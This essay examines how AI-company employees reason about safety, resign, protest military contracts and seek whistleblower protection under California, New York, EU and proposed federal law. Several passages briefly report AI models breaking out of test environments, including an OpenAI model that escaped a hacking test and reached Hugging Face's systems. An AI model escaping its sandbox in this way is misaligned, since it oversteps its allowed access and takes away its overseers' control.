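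He also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its alignment research, openness and work on regulation. He praises it for taking in embedded evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety without waiting for anyone else. Those last steps are somewhat at odds with his picture of a company that will hardly ever risk its position. He is still critical overall. He believes Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers models to distil and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its hawkish views have made cooperation harder.

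This is one person's judgement, and he puts no figure on the acceleration. People who leave a company are also more likely than those who stay to think badly of its effects. Zarkesh says his views shifted further during hundreds of conversations after he left, many of them with people at other AI companies, who have their own biases. Anthropic declined to comment, according to a Business Insider report relayed in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei's reply to Calvin a month earlier is the closest thing to an answer. It addresses the charge of hypocrisy fairly well by pointing to real costs to Anthropic, but those costs don't show that Anthropic's participation makes the race slower or safer.

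### Why every company can think it is the careful one

Zarkesh writes that he did not see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left. Motivated reasoning is the habit of reaching the conclusion one wants while feeling that one is only weighing the evidence.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated self-serving bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same file on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When people knew their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the drivers'. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $7,000, and the share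 of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. Other experiments with the same case have also found self-serving guesses on both sides.

The bonus gave them a reason to be honest with themselves, so they were probably not bluffing. Knowing their side changed how they read the file. Employees of AI companies also know their side before they judge which developers are careful, and they have far more at stake than a small bonus.

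Some of the disagreement can be explained without bias. Anthropic can measure care by its biological filters and OpenAI by a model it refused to release, and each may be ahead on its own measure. Staff hear about the difficult deliberations behind their own company's launches but see only the finished launch at a rival. People also tend to join the company they already trust most.

Suppose three companies are equally careful, but each believes it is 10 points safer than the other two. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each thinks its own participation removes 3.3 points of risk. If each month of speed-up adds one point, each company is willing to speed the race up by three months because it still expects to reduce risk overall. If the three speed-ups add together, the companies add nine points of risk.

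None of this proves that a particular company is wrong to think it is the most careful. One of them has to be, and critics can also engage in wishful thinking.

### Telling a sound use from an excuse

Since a developer's sincerity proves so little, outsiders have to look at its conduct. The clearest sign would be a condition for stopping that the company sets in advance and outsiders can check. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if safety proved close to unsolvable, it would sound the alarm and might work to halt AI progress. It did not say what evidence would lead it to do so. Its later promise to pause came closer to such a condition, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026.

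A company that relies on the argument should also be willing to publish its estimate of how much it speeds up the field, since the argument depends on that number. It should also say what a rival would have to do to count as equally careful, because a company that can't imagine any rival earning its trust is probably not weighing the evidence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to start helping it.

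In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, a longtime AI safety researcher who writes online as So8res, is unsure whether it is ever right to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it worse. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. It counts in Amodei's favour that he asked, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), for compulsory outside testing and for government power to block any developer's dangerous models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's leaked draft bill counts somewhat against the company, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law and, on Calvin's reading, made it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

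Most of Anthropic's sacrifices on Amodei's list are of money or political favour, and a company can make many of those and still be first. But delaying the pretraining run gives up some of the lead itself. Outsiders could learn a lot from whether a safety result or a rival's launch ends the delay.

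## How employees act on conscience

Executives will decide when that delay ends, but researchers have to do the training. Jacob Coxon did this work for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. He told *New York Magazine* that the job at first felt much like other mathematical research, and that he thought he could leave philosophy and strategy to other people. By the end he was afraid of the models Anthropic was about to train. The magazine interviewed eight former employees of AI companies. According to Huxiu, a Chinese news site that relayed the interviews, they already knew about the dangers when they joined but came to trust the companies' leaders less.

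### How people quiet a conscience

Most people behave decently partly because they would otherwise condemn themselves. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people can switch off this self-criticism for particular actions, which lets them do serious harm without thinking badly of themselves. He called this moral disengagement. In a 1975 experiment, he and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's poor decisions with what the students believed were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the punishment than when each was personally responsible.

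Sharing responsibility is one of eight methods Bandura described, and at least four of them are easy to find in AI companies. Another is to justify harmful work by pointing to a worthy goal. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as responsible. People can also compare themselves with someone worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

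Google's statement about its classified work for the Pentagon shows the other two, softened language and spread responsibility. The company said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" that was "providing AI services and infrastructure in support of national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). A reader could easily miss that the classified networks in question handle weapons targeting as well as planning and intelligence. Coxon's early feeling that other people would take care of the philosophy was a private way of spreading responsibility.

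Any of these beliefs may be true. Some rivals probably are less careful, and a country may need the military work. Bandura's theory is about what a belief does for the person who holds it, so it can't show that the belief is false. A better test is what the person would do if the belief turned out to be wrong. The belief that rivals are less careful is a reason for staying if the employee would leave on learning otherwise, and an excuse if they would find another argument. It is hard to know this about oneself, as Shaya Zarkesh found looking back on his time at Anthropic.

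### Leaving, speaking up and staying loyal

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives voice time to work. But managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, so they can easily ignore an employee who never would.

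Exit is simplest for a customer, who can escape a bad restaurant by eating somewhere else. A researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to any catastrophe it causes. Hirschman thought people in this position still had a reason to care about the organisation after leaving, and that their choice was often between arguing from inside and from outside. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about its risks.

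Coxon's colleagues argued from inside the company. The day after he resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what the staff believed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks supported Coxon too, and a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) presents Coxon and Hubinger as disagreeing about whether fear of a less careful rival is a good enough reason to keep working. Still, Hubinger's support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, and Coxon's resignation brought Hubinger's estimate to a far larger audience.

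### "Someone else would do it"

Many employees who have doubts stay because they think leaving would change nothing. They reason that the company would replace them with someone nearly as good, so their own work does little harm. Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of this problem in 1973. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, a chemist with a family to support. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George himself doing what he most opposes.

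The replaceability argument is weaker than it looks, even if only consequences matter. Suppose a researcher who moves a company forward by 10 units a year resigns. The company takes three months to find a replacement, who contributes 8 units a year. It therefore loses 4 units of progress in the first year and 2 in every later one. If the replacement comes from a rival, the rival also loses 8 units a year until it finds someone.

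For the most sought-after researchers, the loss would be much larger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that some of their pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. No sensible company would pay that for someone it could easily replace. The argument that one resignation would make no difference is more believable from a junior engineer, but it fails for junior engineers as a group. A company might replace any one of a hundred people within weeks and still be unable to replace all hundred. If each of them stays because of this argument, they never find out what a hundred resignations would do. Coxon made a similar appeal to researchers at all the companies, asking whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions (Fortune, 2026).

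Another reply is that taking part can be wrong even when it makes no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm they knowingly help bring about together, however small their own contribution. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that hardly any airman could have changed the result by staying at home, but it would be strange to conclude that none of them was accountable.

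Complicity is harder to judge in AI because the harm is uncertain and the same model may help doctors and criminals. Complicity also comes in degrees. Someone who trains the next model contributes more directly to its dangers than someone who builds filters against biological weapons, although the filters also help the company sell the model. People can't always know what they are contributing to. In an interview in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher described taking pride in building AI for good, then learning that the military might use the same improvements in ways that could harm people.

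The best case for staying is that a careful insider can do things an outsider can't, such as study unreleased models and fix faults before release. If someone's safety work lowered the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save more than 800,000 lives on average. But if that person's presence also helped the company recruit and reassure regulators, and so sped up the race enough to add two hundredths of a point to that risk, staying would do more harm than good.

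Staying can also become a habit. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the US government during the Vietnam war, later described what he called the "effectiveness trap". Officials who doubted the war kept quiet on one decision so that they would have more influence over the next. Their colleagues came to treat the known doubters as house critics, whose objections they expected and did not have to act on. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would be reason enough to leave, and by telling a friend outside the company what they decided.

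### What employees asked for and what they got

| Case | What employees wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven, 2018 | An end to analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew the pledge in 2025 |
| Departures from OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 | More priority for safety over products | OpenAI disbanded one team and created a safety committee |
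| Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Sharma made no specific demand. Hitzig opposed OpenAI's advertising strategy | No known change in policy |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February and March 2026 | Refusal of two military uses of AI | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, then added limits on surveillance. Google signed in April |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researchers should demand different conditions | Politicians responded, and chief executives called for a slowdown |

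The Maven protest is the clearest success. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition, several resigned, and management gave in. This kept Google out of the project but didn't stop it, because Palantir took over the work. The original contract was worth a few million dollars, and Palantir's investment in Maven has since grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The employees also won a written pledge, which Google removed in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

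Google's employees tried again in April 2026. More than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google could not see how the Pentagon used its models on a network cut off from the internet. News of the letter came out on a Monday, and Google signed a deal for classified work with the Pentagon at four that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this language does not bind the Pentagon.

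In 2018 Google only had to give up a small contract, but by April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. Google still had some ethical limits. In February it had withdrawn from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. An internal review with the power to stop a project may have achieved more that year than the public letter did.

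The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" tried to solve the same problem across companies. Its signatories, from Google and OpenAI, asked both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They accused the government of playing the companies off against each other by making each afraid that its rival would agree first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. This is good reasoning for a stag hunt, in which each company would refuse if it could count on the others to do so. But the employees could report only their own positions, and they did not decide which contracts their companies signed.

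Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to its own Pentagon deal that day. A robotics manager resigned over the deal, other researchers criticised it in public, and customers moved to Claude. By 3 March, Altman had called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new terms. These bar the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The new terms did not address autonomous weapons. The protest therefore won a concession on one of its two demands, although it's hard to separate the influence of the staff from that of the customers.

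Resignations have generally produced less definite results. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, left, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but he said the team had struggled to get enough. OpenAI disbanded the team and, within two weeks, formed a safety committee that included Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike, left without criticising the company in public and founded another AI company the next month.

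In February 2026 Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, writing that the world was "in peril". He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. The letter was hard to act on because he named no decision for Anthropic to reverse. About two weeks later the company gave up its promise to pause. Hitzig, who left OpenAI at about the same time, raised a more specific concern in the *New York Times*. She wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears and relationships, and warned that advertising built on this record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent.

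*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed him.

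Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of these events more than it caused them. More than 1,000 employees had already asked for ways to slow development in July, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments over the summer. Lichtenberg also points to public anger about data centres, which had made voters more willing to think badly of AI companies. He adds a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable the more often they hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

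The companies also kept building. On 28 August, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, and it told reporters so on the day Coxon resigned.

In October another member of OpenAI's safety staff left with a more practical demand. David Robinson, who had led its work on transparency, wrote that the company had thrived "by trial and error" and that this no longer worked. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where careful planning and layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It had started on both before he left, so his departure can't have done much to cause either.

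### Who is left after the careful people leave

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave. If 15 of the 30 especially cautious employees at a company of 100 resign in protest, the cautious share of its staff falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85).

| After 15 cautious people leave | Cautious share of staff |
|---|---|
| Nobody replaces them | 17.6% |
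| 15 new employees, 30% of them cautious | 19.5% |
| 15 new employees, 10% of them cautious | 16.5% |
| 15 new employees, all of them cautious | 30% |

When cautious employees resign, hiring does little to make up for their loss unless the company specifically looks for other cautious people. A company that has just had 15 public resignations may well avoid hiring cautious people, and they may choose not to apply.

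The percentages overstate the damage in one respect, because AI companies do not make decisions by staff vote. If managers were already ignoring the 30 people, little changes when half of them leave. But the percentages can also understate the damage, because losing the head of a safety team matters more than losing one of its members, and the 15 who leave might be the entire team that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

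Employees who leave can also make another company more cautious. If all 15 joined a second company with the same mix of staff, its cautious share would rise from 30% to 39%. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he left OpenAI. Moves like his improve safety if the more careful company builds the most powerful systems first, and reduce it if the company they left does. When Coxon left Anthropic, he said he was leaving the industry altogether, so no other developer gained from his departure.

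The public can learn something from a resignation that it would not otherwise learn. A resignation is more believable than a complaint when the person gives something up by leaving. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, or become his own. He kept his stake in OpenAI, so he still had some financial interest in the AI race, but he gave up a lot to criticise his latest employer.

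One resignation in a large company is weak evidence that something is wrong. Suppose 200 cautious people work at a company, and each has a 1% chance of resigning publicly in a given year if the company is behaving well and a 3% chance if it is hiding a serious problem. Someone who starts with a 20% suspicion of such a problem and learns that at least one person has resigned should raise it only to about 22%, because a well-behaved company would have an 87% chance of at least one resignation. If exactly six people resigned, the suspicion should rise to about 78%, assuming each decided independently. If the first resignation inspired the other five, those five add much less evidence.

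The information a departing employee reveals therefore matters more than the departure itself. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would have to cut corners later, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. His resignation is good evidence about the mood inside Anthropic, particularly since three colleagues confirmed parts of it, but it doesn't expose any particular failure. Vague warnings also lose force with repetition. After Sharma's letter, PC Gamer quoted a joke that the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre".

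Quitting seems most useful for employees who have little influence inside the company and something specific to tell the public. Someone who can still stop a bad release, or who has nothing new to tell the public, will usually do more good by staying, as long as managers sometimes change their minds.

### What gives staff leverage

Employees' power comes mainly from their scarce skills. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers criticised it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI, however, attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. Companies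 had also begun to expect regulation and to want to help shape it, so the researchers were probably pushing for something executives were already considering.

Employees have more influence when a large share of the workforce acts together. More than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, and they got their chief executive back within days. Google had about 187,000 employees in 2025, according to Lee (2026), so the 580 who signed the April letter were about 0.3% of the workforce. In 2018, 4,000 people signed a letter when the workforce was less than half as large. The 580 included senior DeepMind researchers whom Google would find hard to replace, but signing a letter is a much weaker threat than promising to resign.

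The timing of an objection also affects what it can achieve. OpenAI's critics objected within days of a rushed deal, when Altman could still present changes as completing unfinished work. The Google letter became public only hours before the company signed its deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had spent two months trying to prevent that deal, but many of his colleagues did not know Google was negotiating one.

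A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs across the industry have also made employees more nervous about their jobs. A third of those who signed the April letter asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had regularly posted about AI safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, particularly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the firings were a fair punishment for a security breach or a convenient way to remove critics, but in either case they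 give colleagues a new reason to hesitate before speaking up.

Equity weakens employees' leverage. People whose shares have not vested lose money by leaving, and people who hold a lot of stock lose money if their warnings frighten investors. Many who resigned from other companies over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their stock vested. Loyalty can hold people back even when no money is at stake. An employee who likes and respects their colleagues may find it easier to sign a letter about the Pentagon than to say that the team's own project should stop.

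In the longer run, AI may weaken employees' influence. If people do all of a company's research and a tenth of them leave, the company loses roughly a tenth of its output. If AI systems do 80% of the work without much help, it loses about 2%. One Anthropic employee said in an internal survey that it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". For now, researchers supply ideas and direction, and the people who do the last tasks AI can't do may become more valuable for a while. But employees who mean to use their influence probably shouldn't count on having it for long.

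That influence is also not always good for the public. The researchers, like the executives, are unelected, and policymakers have complained to Curi that OpenAI now supports a rule one month and opposes it the next. A small group with scarce skills could use the same leverage to block a sensible safeguard that slowed its own research.

### Employees who think the alarm is overdone

Plenty of people inside these companies don't share Coxon's fears. In November Axios interviewed more than 20 people who knew about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some were convinced that people could keep control of AI even if its abilities grew sharply, while others wanted to pause training new models, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational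 stakes". That may be true of some, but others may have understood the argument and rejected it.

People who doubt warnings of an AI catastrophe have reasonable grounds. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and many gave lower figures. Insiders have also raised false alarms. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The engineer was wrong about the timing, but the events of the summer of 2026 make the underlying worry harder to dismiss.

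Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and expects AI to cure diseases can carry on in good conscience. To them, slowing down would seem the greater wrong, since people would die waiting for treatments. Bandura's list also applies to the other side, because a person who believes that humanity is at stake might use the goal of saving it to excuse exaggerating the evidence or breaking a promise of confidentiality.

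Newport himself is criticizing the people in between, who say that their work has a substantial chance of killing everyone and then go back to it. Hubinger can answer, as others who work on alignment can, that his research makes that outcome less likely. It is much harder for someone who shares his estimate to give that answer if they spend the day making models more capable.

It is hard to know how many employees are worried and how many are content. Content employees have little reason to resign or write a viral post, so the public mostly hears from the worried ones, though loyalty and equity keep some of them quiet. An anonymous survey by an outside body, with the same questions at every company, would be a much better guide than counting posts. It could also include a question about what employees would need to see before they stopped work.

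## Legal protection for employees who speak up

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. These laws suit accounting fraud better than AI, because many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no illegal conduct. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government. Federal law protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when they come from government employees. To be protected, private-sector workers mostly have to report a particular kind of wrongdoing.

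### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI also controlled the sales in which staff could turn equity into cash, so it could make even the equity they kept hard to sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the news site Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then found Altman's signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from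 the promise.

OpenAI could keep former employees quiet just by threatening to cancel their equity, because anyone who said nothing never found out whether the company was bluffing. It ended the practice because of bad publicity, not because a court or regulator forced it to.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the 13 worked at OpenAI or had done so. All four who were still there signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

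1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. To give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

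The fourth promise is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories limited it by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public.

Companies have given employees some protection through their own policies. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it offered an anonymous hotline and confirmed that staff may report to government agencies. That same month Anthropic added commitments to its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously and that no non-disparagement clause would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Neither company promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information. A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, so employees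 have good reason to want legal protection.

### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, includes protections written for AI employees. New York's RAISE Act does not, so workers there rely on the state's general labour law, which, unusually, protects warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. The European Union applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act. In the US Senate, Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

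| | California (SB 53) | New York (labour law) | European Union | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and those who help them | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
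| **What they may report** | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | A broken law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | A broken federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| **To whom** | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues in safety roles who can investigate | Supervisors and public bodies | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
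| **Main remedies** | Court orders and legal fees, on top of those in other laws | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | In force | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Not yet passed |

PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), listed the federal bill as still with a Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still debating in early December. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports, some months before the directive's protections covered the people who might use it.

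The special whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exclude a researcher who discovers a danger while training models, unless managing such risks is part of the job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for restricting who is eligible. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees, but only when they report violations of the law.

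Outside testers may spot a developer's failures before its own staff do, but they usually work for someone else. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the federal bill would not treat an evaluation organisation's staff as employees or contractors of the developer they are testing. The assessors whom OpenAI is admitting would probably be unprotected for this reason. OpenAI could not fire them, but a developer can end a tester's access, and the tester cannot do the work without it.

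**What employees may report.** California law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack with little supervision, or escaping control. Bad medical advice from a model would not qualify, even if it harmed thousands of people in separate incidents.

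The federal bill sets a lower threshold, but Gitau and colleagues object to its reference to a company's failure "to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could then defend almost any action, perhaps a single meeting, as an appropriate response. Grassley could solve this by deleting the phrase.

The federal bill forbids retaliating against a whistleblower by firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or otherwise discriminating against them. It does not mention equity or visas, which matter a great deal to AI researchers. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year, loses $2 million in equity when the company fires them, and wins in court after two years without work. Double back pay on the salary comes to $1.2 million, less than half of the $2.6 million they lost. If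 the court counted the equity as pay, they would receive $5.2 million. Other damages might cover the equity, but the case law is unsettled, so someone deciding whether to speak up can't rely on a favourable ruling.

It is also hard to prove why a company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot determine why she was fired, and a court might not be able to either if she had to prove the company's motive. Under SB 53 and the federal bill, an employee needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. California then requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

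Under SB 53, a judge can order a company to undo an employee's punishment before the case is decided, and must consider how the punishment might frighten colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. Gitau and colleagues want to add similar early relief to the federal bill. For an engineer whose shares are about to vest, early relief could be worth more than an award of double back pay.

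SB 53 is also stronger on secrecy agreements, at least for the few employees it covers, because it bars developers from making contracts that stop those employees from reporting. The federal bill only prevents a company from enforcing such a contract against someone who has already spoken. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 government audit that found that broad agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. American financial regulators already punish companies just for imposing these agreements, and one case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty.

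There is little public evidence yet of how the AI protections work in practice. The closest test is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in California in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that an xAI co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give company leaders a presentation on safety. xAI did not immediately comment. SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, and his complaint illustrates the older law's requirement that safety concerns be tied to illegal conduct. Kim argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", rather than just that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was dangerous.

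### A skipped safety test

Suppose an engineer at a large developer believes that managers skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. No law required that test. The engineer trains models and has no formal responsibility for safety.

In California, the engineer's protection depends on what the company has promised. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promised the test, skipping it broke the law, and the state's older whistleblower law protects the engineer for telling the Attorney General or a manager. Otherwise, the engineer probably has no protection. A colleague on the safety team would have some protection, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk.

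So a company that promises fewer tests gives its staff fewer breaches to report. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2025) saw a similar danger when it commented on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, and it urged the state to protect warnings about public safety even when a company had followed its own policies.

An engineer in a New York office would be better off. They could go to a public body, normally after trying to tell a supervisor, if they reasonably believed that the untested model posed a substantial and specific danger. A missing test would not be enough on its own. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them but does not list every test, so an engineer there could reasonably suspect a breach. Someone in San Francisco could also report to the AI Office, but would struggle to enforce European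 protections against a Californian employer.

| | Telling a regulator | Telling a manager who can investigate | Telling other colleagues | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, test promised in the framework** | Protected | Protected | No clear protection | Not protected |
| **California, test not promised** | Safety staff only, for catastrophic risks | Safety staff only, for catastrophic risks | No clear protection | Not protected |
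| **New York** | Protected if the danger is serious enough | Protected if the danger is serious enough | No clear protection | Not protected |
| **European Union** | Protected if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach | Protected if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach | No clear protection | Only if the authorities fail to act, or in cases such as an emergency |
| **Proposed federal act** | Protected if the danger is serious and the company responded badly | Protected on the same condition | No clear protection | Not protected |

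American labour law may help colleagues who act together over their working conditions, but a model's danger to the public is not obviously one. Securities law offers another route at companies with public shareholders, which now include Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. If the company had told investors that it ran the test, the engineer could report a possible fraud. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees can already seek protection this way, so an employee might be safer reporting that a company misled its shareholders than that it endangered the public.

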